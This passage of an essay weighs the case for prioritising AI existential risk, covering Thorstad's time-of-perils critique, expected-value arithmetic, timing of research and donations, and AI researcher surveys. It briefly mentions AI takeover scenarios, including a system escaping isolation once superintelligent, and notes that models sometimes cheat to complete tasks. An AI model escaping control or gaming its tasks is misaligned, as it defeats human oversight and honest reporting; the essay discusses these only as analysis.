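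The common view that worse dangers deserve more effort therefore holds only when the dangerous period is short. In the formula, raising *r* increases the long-term benefit until *r* reaches 1/*N*. More risk always makes prevention more valuable if the danger lasts one century, but if it lasts ten, raising the risk above 10% per century makes prevention less valuable.

If the risk after this century were 0.01% per century, humanity would survive for another 10,000 centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, that comes to 10¹⁴ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Anyone who combines that estimate with a high risk this century is in effect assuming that the danger will almost disappear by the century's end. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes over the next hundred years at 0.01%, so a 2,000-fold fall from 20% to that level would mean removing nearly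 all the danger that people create.

Being unsure how high the risk is does not remove the need for this assumption. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%, and never changes. The future is then worth about 5,000*v* on average, because humanity would probably last a very long time if the risk were 0.01%. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains only 0.1*v* in either case. Prevention is worth hundreds of centuries only if the risk is high now and low later.

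### Why people expect AI to end the danger

Thorstad examines three reasons, none involving AI, for expecting the risk to fall. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power, which he finds too vague to support a fall of the size required. His example is greater unity between nations. Several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a government that looked after everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as any of these countries does. That would be a good reason to take existential risk more seriously, but a factor of twenty is far too small to explain a 2,000-fold reduction in risk.

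Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise, economic argument. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk may rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he points out that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people worry about most come from technology. Safety research can also create new risks. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to steer them towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

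The remaining suggestion is to settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection from a superintelligence, or from someone determined to spread a pathogen everywhere. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away.

None of these objections applies to an AI system powerful enough to control the other dangers. McAleese argues that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from future biotechnology and nanotechnology. In a list reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman says that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, would block threats from misaligned AI. He adds that AI systems could police a ban on weapons of mass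 destruction for billions of years. Shulman expected the world to settle eventually into some stable state, and thought it more likely than not that civilisation would become robust enough to last.

Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. He addresses the danger from AI separately, in his 2026 paper on power-seeking. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), a forum post, suggested that the arguments without AI are too weak to support the kind of time of perils the case needs. Some readers answered that he had examined only the arguments people had already written down, and that better institutions might one day end the time of perils instead. Nobody has yet worked out such an argument in detail, so the case still rests mostly on a forecast about AI.

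The case itself gives that forecast some support. Anyone who believes AI could wipe out humanity, even if we lived on several planets, must believe it could become extremely powerful. An aligned system with the same abilities should then be able to prevent many catastrophes. But an AI system might be able to cause one catastrophe without being able to prevent every catastrophe for a million years, which is harder.

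In Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) sets out 18 premises that a strong version of the argument may need. Five of them concern the end of the danger:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also prevents anyone from later building dangerous misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad aims ever controls it.
- No unforeseen risk defeats it.

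Each of these is open to doubt. Biotechnology, for instance, may give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders. AI would then have to stop every would-be attacker, which might take more surveillance than people would accept. Developers may also have to give up some of a system's abilities to keep it aligned, leaving it less able to handle other dangers. AI might also make some of those dangers worse by speeding up arms races.

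### How much the date matters

The case depends on AI making humanity much safer within a few centuries, but not on AI arriving this decade. With the figures used above, if AI lowers the risk to 0.01% by the end of this century, the gain is 200*v*, whether that happens in 2035 or 2095. If it takes three centuries, the gain is still 128*v*.

Waiting several decades carries some risk. If the 20% is spread evenly over the century, the chance of surviving ten years is about 98%, and the chance of surviving eighty is about 84%. This probably overstates the difference, because much of the 20% may be the risk from building superintelligence, which does not grow while people wait.

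How safe the world becomes after the danger ends matters far more than when it ends. If AI ends the danger after one century but the later risk is a hundred times higher, at 1% per century, the gain drops from 200*v* to 2*v*. Delaying the end of the danger from one century to five cuts the gain by only about 60%. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability are not evidence about how well it would protect people for the next million years.

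The date matters more to someone choosing which risk to work on. If superintelligence is three centuries away, getting through this century is still very valuable, but AI contributes little to this century's risk, so the argument would favour work on pandemics or nuclear war. Putting AI risk first therefore very probably requires superintelligence to arrive this century, although putting existential risk in general first does not.

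### Other reasons for a smaller future

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates, including Bostrom's estimate of the value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. That estimate requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad objects that a reduction that sounds tiny over the whole future would require an enormous change in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that people today cannot control.

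He also criticises estimates that treat one danger as if it were the only one, since people who avoid a pandemic may still die in a later war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad instead assumes a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and counts the 1% cut only in the present century. This raises the cost to $250 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

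Thorstad's third objection is that most estimates of future lives assume the population will stay near the number the Earth could support, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. At that rate, no more than twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. If the total is 30 billion, $100 spent on reducing a 0.1% risk from AI saves 0.03 lives, about as many as $100 spent on bednets. An end to the time of perils would not change this, because a shrinking population would have few descendants even if it were safe.

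The same issue arises in much more optimistic models. Thorstad takes one from Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins settling the stars within a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending on extinction risk beats spending on global health only if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that each new settlement needs a thousand years to grow before it sends people to the next star, five light-years away. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

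One critic replied that these are disputed assumptions about the future, not mathematical mistakes, and that seems right. Bostrom's calculation is correct if humanity will otherwise last a billion years, and nobody can predict birth rates thousands of years from now. Thorstad also leaves out digital minds, whose numbers might not depend on human birth rates. His corrections are most useful as a reminder that "conservative" estimates of the future already assume a good deal of luck. They cannot show that a very large future is impossible, and people whose argument relies on such a future need only a small chance of it.

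### Is a small chance enough?

Even a small chance that the danger will end can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it ends after this century, leaving a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that it never ends. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 2.1*v*, which is 21 times the gain if the danger were certain never to end. A 1 in 2,000 chance of it ending would still double that baseline gain. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, a one in a million chance would make the gain about two million *v*.

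This is the most common reply to Thorstad, though not everyone found it decisive. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, still asked other effective altruists whether a good answer existed. Later that year, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argued that the future might hold 10⁵² happy people, and that Thorstad's corrections reduce that number by far too few orders of magnitude to matter. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, complained that he pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right.

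Thorstad concedes that, on many assumptions, a one in a million chance of a short time of perils followed by very low risk is enough to give prevention astronomical value. But he thinks people need a positive argument before assigning even that probability. The hypothesis requires risk to rise sharply, fall to almost nothing and stay there permanently, and few quantities in nature behave like that. Thorstad says models in which risk declines gradually face the same problem, since they have a similar shape and their proponents still have to explain why risk would fall while technology keeps advancing.

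His opponents answer that it would be just as strange for risk to stay at 20% for thousands of years. Humanity faced little existential risk for most of its history, so a return to low risk is not obviously less likely than a permanent change to high risk. This is a good reason not to dismiss the hypothesis. Thorstad's 2022 working paper called it "probably false", while *High risk, low reward* says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. If we know nothing more, a probability of 1% or even 10% seems reasonable, which makes the gain about 2*v* to 20*v*.

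A temporary fall in risk is worth much less. Thorstad suggests that risk might stay low for long periods but rise occasionally, as people invent new weapons or choose reckless leaders. If the later risk is 0.01% in 99 of every 100 centuries but returns to 20% in the hundredth, the gain is about 10*v* instead of 200*v*. The probability therefore has to apply to a future that is extremely safe nearly all the time, not just to a safer one.

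Bernard illustrates how quickly that probability might shrink. If his 18 premises were all necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. He warns against taking these numbers seriously, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are likely to be true or false together. For example, an AI system that could defeat engineered pandemics would also be more likely to defeat a misaligned rival.

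Several of his premises concern the present danger from AI or the value of future lives, which Thorstad's formula already includes, so the five about the end of the danger are a fairer test. Giving each a probability of 50% makes the chance that all five hold about 3%, and giving each 90% makes it about 59%. If the risk would fall to 0.01% after this century when all five hold, the expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is roughly 6*v* at 50% each and 118*v* at 90% each.

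Thorstad's broader answer is that doubt about the time of perils is only one of several doubts, which together could defeat the case even if none does so alone. He imagines someone who thinks reducing existential risk is 10¹⁵ times as valuable as the best alternative. Giving the time of perils a 1 in 100,000 chance divides that figure by 100,000. Doubts about the moral theory might divide it by another ten, and the possibility that the future will be bad might divide it by ten again.

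Whether doubts could erase AI risk's lead over bednets depends on how large that lead is to begin with. With Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future, AI risk starts 4,000 times ahead, or 400,000 times with Ord's higher risk, and a few serious doubts could remove either lead. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the lead is at least 40 trillion times and would survive almost any set of doubts. The reply that a small chance is enough is therefore strongest when it relies on the largest estimates of the future, which are also the most speculative.

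Resting the case on future generations invites the charge of fanaticism, as Bentham's Bulldog's numbers illustrate. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future holds 10⁵² people, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ is worth 10²⁸ lives in expectation. On that reasoning, a donor should prefer an almost undetectable reduction in extinction risk to saving everyone alive today from malaria.

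Many people take this as a reason to give very small probabilities less weight, and Bernard notes that decision rules that do this are much less sensitive to remote possibilities. But if we ignore every probability below some threshold, a tiny change in the odds can make an extremely valuable chance count for nothing. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids both problems.

The case for reducing AI risk can avoid the most extreme gambles, though. If AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe this century, and $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, the spending has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If there is then a 1% chance that the danger ends, the chance of securing a long future is 1 in 100,000. Safety regulators routinely deal with probabilities that small. A single donor's chance of making the difference is much smaller, as is a single voter's chance of deciding an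 election.

The case also does not depend on the largest estimates of future lives. With the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, a 0.1% risk from AI and a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century, $100 spent on reducing the risk saves about one life in expectation, roughly 40 times as many as the same money spent on bednets. That lead depends on how much of the risk a billion dollars can remove, not on a short timeline or a one in a trillion chance of a galactic civilisation. If Greaves and MacAskill's guess that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk is a hundred times too high, bednets save more than twice as many lives per dollar.

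## What should be done differently if advanced AI is five, twenty or eighty years away?

How much higher a priority AI risk is than other causes depends heavily on *S*, the share of the risk that a unit of work removes. People today may be able to do little about even an enormous danger, perhaps because they cannot tell what the dangerous systems will look like, or because others will do the same work better later.

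### Importance and leverage

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists in London, Ben Garfinkel separated the importance of AI from people's leverage over it. He began with an argument that many of his listeners probably accepted, that working on AI must be a good way to improve the future because effects on future generations matter most, technology will transform the world, and AI is likely to transform it more than most technologies will.

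Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows from them. Electricity, steel and the steam engine all changed the world, but it is hard to say what anyone could have done early on to improve their effects in a lasting and foreseeable way. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people living today. It is not clear that he could have done much. To make much difference, he would have needed to find an outcome that could still go either way and that, once settled, would predictably stay good or bad for a very long time.

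Garfinkel looked for this kind of leverage in the instability that AI might cause, in irreversible decisions about AI, and in accidents.

Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI. This might make war between great powers more likely, for example by shifting the balance of power or by leading governments to misread each other. Garfinkel found such dangers plausible, but so few people had studied them that nobody knew how worried to be. For longtermists to prioritise these dangers, the damage would also have to last for many generations, and he doubted that a mid-sized war by historical standards would do that.

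Some past decisions, such as the design of the US Constitution, have lasted for centuries, and decisions about who controls AI might last even longer. Garfinkel argued that such cases are rare. The major religions are the most prominent examples lasting thousands of years, and people could seldom have predicted which choices would turn out well. He did not expect any truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was quite rapid.

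The fear of accidents rested mainly on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and on essays by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the usual story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Somebody then gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and the system takes over the world's resources to pursue it. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a sudden jump. The system in the story also becomes capable before it is given a goal, whereas in machine learning engineers usually choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system's abilities then grow. Engineers had already trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so he was not sure why human preferences should be much harder to learn. He added that he was not a technical researcher and that none of his objections was decisive.

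Despite these doubts, Garfinkel still favoured work on AI. He knew of no cause that offered much assurance of improving the distant future, and he thought that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. But he complained that nobody had worked out the arguments in enough detail to show how much effective altruists should stake on AI. Two years later, in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that some of the more recent arguments amounted to a couple of blog posts, and that if the whole case depended on those, he would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending.

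Garfinkel also rejected the view that a distant danger needs no work now. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but Garfinkel thought nobody could be confident enough about when advanced AI will arrive to rely on that argument. He agreed, however, that the date affects how much influence people have today. If people hand over control to machines gradually, over a thousand years, nobody today can do much to shape how that ends.

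### How well have his doubts held up?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thought the talk showed that the case for AI risk lacked good critics. In his view, nobody qualified was seriously trying to refute it, because sceptics such as Ng and Yann LeCun thought it too obviously wrong to be worth their time. Krueger agreed that the paperclip story is a poor fit for modern machine learning, but pointed out that a takeover does not require a sudden jump. A system could improve gradually while its developers kept it isolated, and already be superintelligent by the time it escaped.

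Krueger disagreed with Garfinkel about leverage. Uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm the far future lowers its expected value, but the size of the possible effect raises it. He thought the two mostly cancel out, so it is often worth making a guess and acting on it. This works only if the guess is better than chance. Someone who is right 51% of the time, and does as much harm when wrong as good when right, keeps 2% of the value at stake, which may still be a great deal. At 50% they keep none of it, and Garfinkel's Englishman may well have been in that position.

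Commenters on Garfinkel's talk argued that people today are better placed than the Englishman was. An AI accident might kill everyone, and preventing that would have a lasting effect that nobody could have achieved by improving the steam engine. AI can also take many forms, whereas a wheel has to be round, so early choices might influence which kind of system becomes dominant.

Some of Garfinkel's doubts look weaker now than in 2018. The case then lacked a careful statement and a serious critic, but Carlsmith has since written out the argument premise by premise, and Thorstad has criticised it in detail. Garfinkel also worried that most AI researchers who heard the argument found it implausible. Some of the most eminent, including Hinton and Bengio, have since signed the statement on extinction risk. His expectation that no irreversible decision was near is also harder to defend now that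 many forecasters put AGI within ten or twenty years.

Other developments support him. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) observes that AI progress has been continuous, and that models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. These observations count against the sudden jump and the misunderstood goal in the paperclip story. She also notes that models sometimes cheat to complete a task. In 2020 Garfinkel had suggested that if progress was gradual, people would see small failures like these before catastrophic ones, and would have more time to respond. But he also said that climate change shows people can see a problem coming and still not do enough about it.

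One of Garfinkel's reasons for optimism has also weakened. He favoured working on AI partly because so few people did, but Ord says in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that AI governance alone now has hundreds of practitioners.

### Working now or later

People who do have leverage must still decide when to use it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that a different kind mattered, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He therefore thought that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

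Ord thought other kinds of work could be worth ten times more if done early. Training benefits the rest of a career, and a movement heading the wrong way loses less if it changes course sooner. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

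He assumed human-level AI would arrive around 2040 or 2050. He therefore advised effective altruists to spend the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and deciding what to prioritise, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract academics to the field. If AI is only five years away, most of this advice is reversed, because researchers can already see the dangerous systems about as clearly as they ever will, and new recruits will have little time to contribute.

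Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave more weight to early dangers. He expected more people to work on AI risk in future and each extra person to add less, so early work should count for more. He also thought people might be neglecting the possibility that AI would come soon. He considered this unlikely, but if it happened, nobody would get a later chance to prepare.

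His reasoning can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives soon, when researchers have done 100 person-years of relevant work, and a 90% chance that it arrives much later, when they have done 10,000. If each doubling of the total work reduces the risk by the same amount, the value of one more person-year is proportional to

probability of the scenario / total work done by then

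This gives 0.001 for the early scenario and 0.00009 for the late one, so preparing for early AI is worth about eleven times as much even though early AI is nine times less likely. But if researchers will have done 2,000 person-years of work by the early date, the value for the early scenario falls to 0.00005, and preparing for late AI is better. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore weakens as more people work on early AI.

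### Money that can wait

Money is less vulnerable to nearsightedness than research, because donors can decide later what to spend it on. The EA Forum's *Patient altruism* defines patient philanthropy as the view that donors should invest their money now and give it away later. Its best-known advocate, the economist Philip Trammell, argued in a conversation titled *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that donors who wait will have more money and know better how to use it.

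When a donor should spend also depends on other donors' plans. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders of the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one starts spending later. A patient donor who expects others to spend quickly on AI safety therefore has a reason to save, but only if there will still be time to use the money.

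Whether it is better to donate now or invest the money and donate later depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose that investments earn 5% a year after inflation, that a dollar achieves as much later as it does now, and that money left over when advanced AI arrives is useless. Money invested for five years would grow by 28%. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so there is about an 80% chance that the money will still be useful. Waiting is then worth about 1.02 times as much as giving now (1.28 × 0.8). If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 50%, waiting would be worth only 0.64 times as much.

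The calculation leaves out any change in what a dollar can achieve. Donors who wait may know more, but their money will do less if other people have already funded the best projects. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* admits that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

More detailed models give different answers about how quickly donors should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work*, tentatively conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. In the model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best rate never rises above 5%, even when AI is likely to come soon. In both models, donors should spend faster when timelines are short,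 but the best rate for a given timeline could still be 5% or 35%, depending on the other assumptions.

Misjudging when advanced AI will arrive can make a funder's spending less effective. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considers a funder who is almost certain of a medium timeline, then becomes convinced of a short one. With Cook's best-guess inputs, the funder achieves 40% more by changing the spending plan to match than by keeping the old one. The gain is 20% if the funder's view shifts from short to medium instead. On these figures, a funder loses more by expecting AI too late than by expecting it too early.

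### Does a later date make the world safer?

McAleese asked which arrival date would leave humanity with the lowest total risk. He guessed that each year of research removes about one percentage point of the risk from superintelligence. If so, waiting another year lowers the total risk whenever other dangers add less than one point in that year. On Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 points a year. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

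New technologies other than AI are a larger concern. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks from technology add up to about 8% this century, compared with 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from all of them, so if it were built first, humanity might have to survive only one dangerous transition instead of several. McAleese concluded that the later arrival of advanced AI could raise total risk if these other dangers are greater than the risk from AI, or are growing.

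By his own numbers, this is less likely than it sounds. Spread over a century, the 8% risk from other dangers is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the reduction he expects from a year of safety research. But the gains from research will probably shrink. If the yearly gain halves every ten years, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 35 years. The other risks may also be concentrated in a few years. If anyone can make a deadly pathogen by 2045, delaying superintelligence from 2040 to 2050 could add far more risk than the average suggests.

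Delay could also make AI itself more dangerous. As computers become cheaper, more groups will be able to afford to build superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team. A great-power war in the meantime would make cooperation between countries harder. McAleese therefore favours what Bostrom calls differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies in general while speeding up protective ones.

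The answer changes again if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026) assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. On McAleese's guess of a 50% initial risk, half of those people would have gained a very long life if superintelligence had arrived in time. A year's wait therefore deprives 1.25% of the population of a very long life, while that year's research saves only 1%. In Bostrom's own calculations, a 50% initial risk justifies waiting about nine years if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, but justifies no wait if it removes 1%. Someone who gives future generations full weight would wait in both cases, as long as the risk from other dangers stays near 0.08 percentage points a year.

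### Planning for three dates

The table applies these arguments to three possible dates. The last column shows what a dollar would grow to by each date at 5% a year after inflation.

| Advanced AI arrives in | Work that gains | Work that loses | $1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Safety research on today's systems; rules that current governments and companies could adopt quickly | Doctorates, new research fields and books | $1.28 |
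| 20 years | Training people, founding organisations, basic research that applies to many kinds of AI | Work tied to today's companies, politicians or models | $2.65 |
| 80 years | Recruiting, saving, and reducing other risks that may come first, such as pandemics | Most research on specific AI systems | $49.56 |

Nobody can simply choose a row, because nobody knows the date. Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, which covers all three rows. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He recommends a mix of projects, with some extra weight on early arrival because humanity is least prepared for it. He thinks governments give early arrival too little weight, but that specialists in AI risk may give it too much and neglect work that takes five years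 or more to produce results.

For example, Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much influence. But if the chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. Fields can also grow a great deal in ten years. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe a decade ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance".

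A later date also makes detailed plans less reliable. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, different companies may lead the industry, and restrictions on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Ord also advises people who warn of imminent AI not to say things that would discredit their position if those years pass without dramatic change.

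### How practice has changed

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has narrowed its work as its staff have come to expect AGI sooner. In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the charity would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, because companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. It would keep its existing material online, but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and set a much higher bar for new articles on other subjects. Biosecurity would still fall within its focus where AI makes the danger worse.

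The current version of 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives two further reasons for the shift. The charity says that people have a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are set, and that it has too few staff to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. It calls the shift a bet that might not succeed, and says that not everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

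80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, when most of its staff expected AGI to take longer. It therefore didn't need to expect AGI soon to put AI first, but that expectation was an important reason it dropped most other research. In early 2026 the charity replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. Ten years is long enough for a student to finish a doctorate and do several years of research, so even a small change in the forecast should affect the charity's advice.

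One effective altruist asked whether 80,000 Hours' shift towards AI could damage its credibility for years if AI progress stalls, and suggested creating a separate organisation for AI careers instead. 80,000 Hours encourages others to set up groups that advise on biosecurity or nuclear careers. Such groups would reduce the loss if its focus on AI turns out to be a mistake.

Hutchinson reports that longtermists focused mainly on human extinction ten years ago, but now often worry more about a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She thinks this is partly because of the speed of AI progress. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to exploit it, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. At an intermediate speed, ambitious people may have time to prepare before institutions adapt. She also mentions growing optimism about alignment and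 the poor state of US government as reasons for the change.

Hutchinson is not sure that these reasons justify the change. Most attempts to influence the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. She suspects longtermists may have changed focus partly because power struggles at AI companies have been so visible, and because more people can agree to oppose concentrated power than to worry about extinction. In 2018 Garfinkel warned about "justification drift", where people stay committed to AI while their reasons keep changing, and he admitted that his own main concern had moved from accidents to instability. But changing reasons can also be a sensible response to evidence, for example if alignment has turned out to be easier than people feared.

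MacAskill defended the change in a reply to Hutchinson. He thinks there is less than a 1% chance that anything will happen by 2100 that permanently stops life from Earth spreading to the stars. Even if AI took control from humanity, he expects the AI would spread and some humans would probably survive. He puts the chance of an event this century that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. Uncertainty about whether anyone can predict such effects lowers that figure, but he doesn't think it does so by enough to change the conclusion. He also estimates that effective altruists devote 10 to 100 times as much money and work to AI safety as to preventing people from using AI to seize power.

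MacAskill surveyed participants at a summit on existential security in February 2026 and received 16 replies. Respondents were asked where a highly capable person should work, and collectively ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative, so the results are weak evidence about longtermists in general.

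Commenters disagreed about whether anything except extinction could have permanent effects. One argued that if settling space would protect humanity from dying out, it might protect political systems and values too, so a dictatorship could last as long as humanity does. On that view, preventing a dictatorship could matter as much as preventing extinction. But preventing a dictatorship requires knowing which institutions to strengthen. If advanced AI is five years away, those are mostly today's governments and companies, but if it is eighty years away, many of them may have disappeared before it arrives.

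## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and how far can they be trusted?

Claims that AI researchers expect human-level machines by a certain date, or see a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity, usually come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at top AI venues. The answers bear on two of the four factors in the case for prioritising AI risk: the chance that advanced AI arrives, and the risk if it does.

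AI Impacts carried out the newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

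These opinions are older than the publication date suggests and predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. These interviews do not make up for the gap in the survey, because Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and those who agreed were mostly people who had views they wanted to share.

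The table compares the four surveys. Its last two columns give the years by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI and of the full automation of labour. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
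| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an expert poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The latest AI Impacts date falls within that range, but the two groups were different and the agreement may be a coincidence. The 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) put even odds at 2060.

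### From thousands of answers to one date

The respondents disagree widely, so the headline date depends on how AI Impacts combines their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) explains the method. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve, to those three points and read off that person's probability for every other year. They then average the probabilities across respondents for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

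An average of this kind can hide disagreement among researchers. In 2023, the average was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Most researchers may have put the chance at 10%, but the average would be the same if a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible.

The date also depends on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. Someone with a settled opinion should give the same forecast either way. In 2023, answers from the group asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while answers from the group asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

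This is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers even when its meaning stays the same. Changes between surveys are therefore more trustworthy than any single date, because AI Impacts used nearly the same questions and the same two framings each time. The combined date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, though the speed of the change suggests that their earlier opinions were not firmly based.

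AI Impacts has since published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code, so anyone can try another way of combining the answers.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

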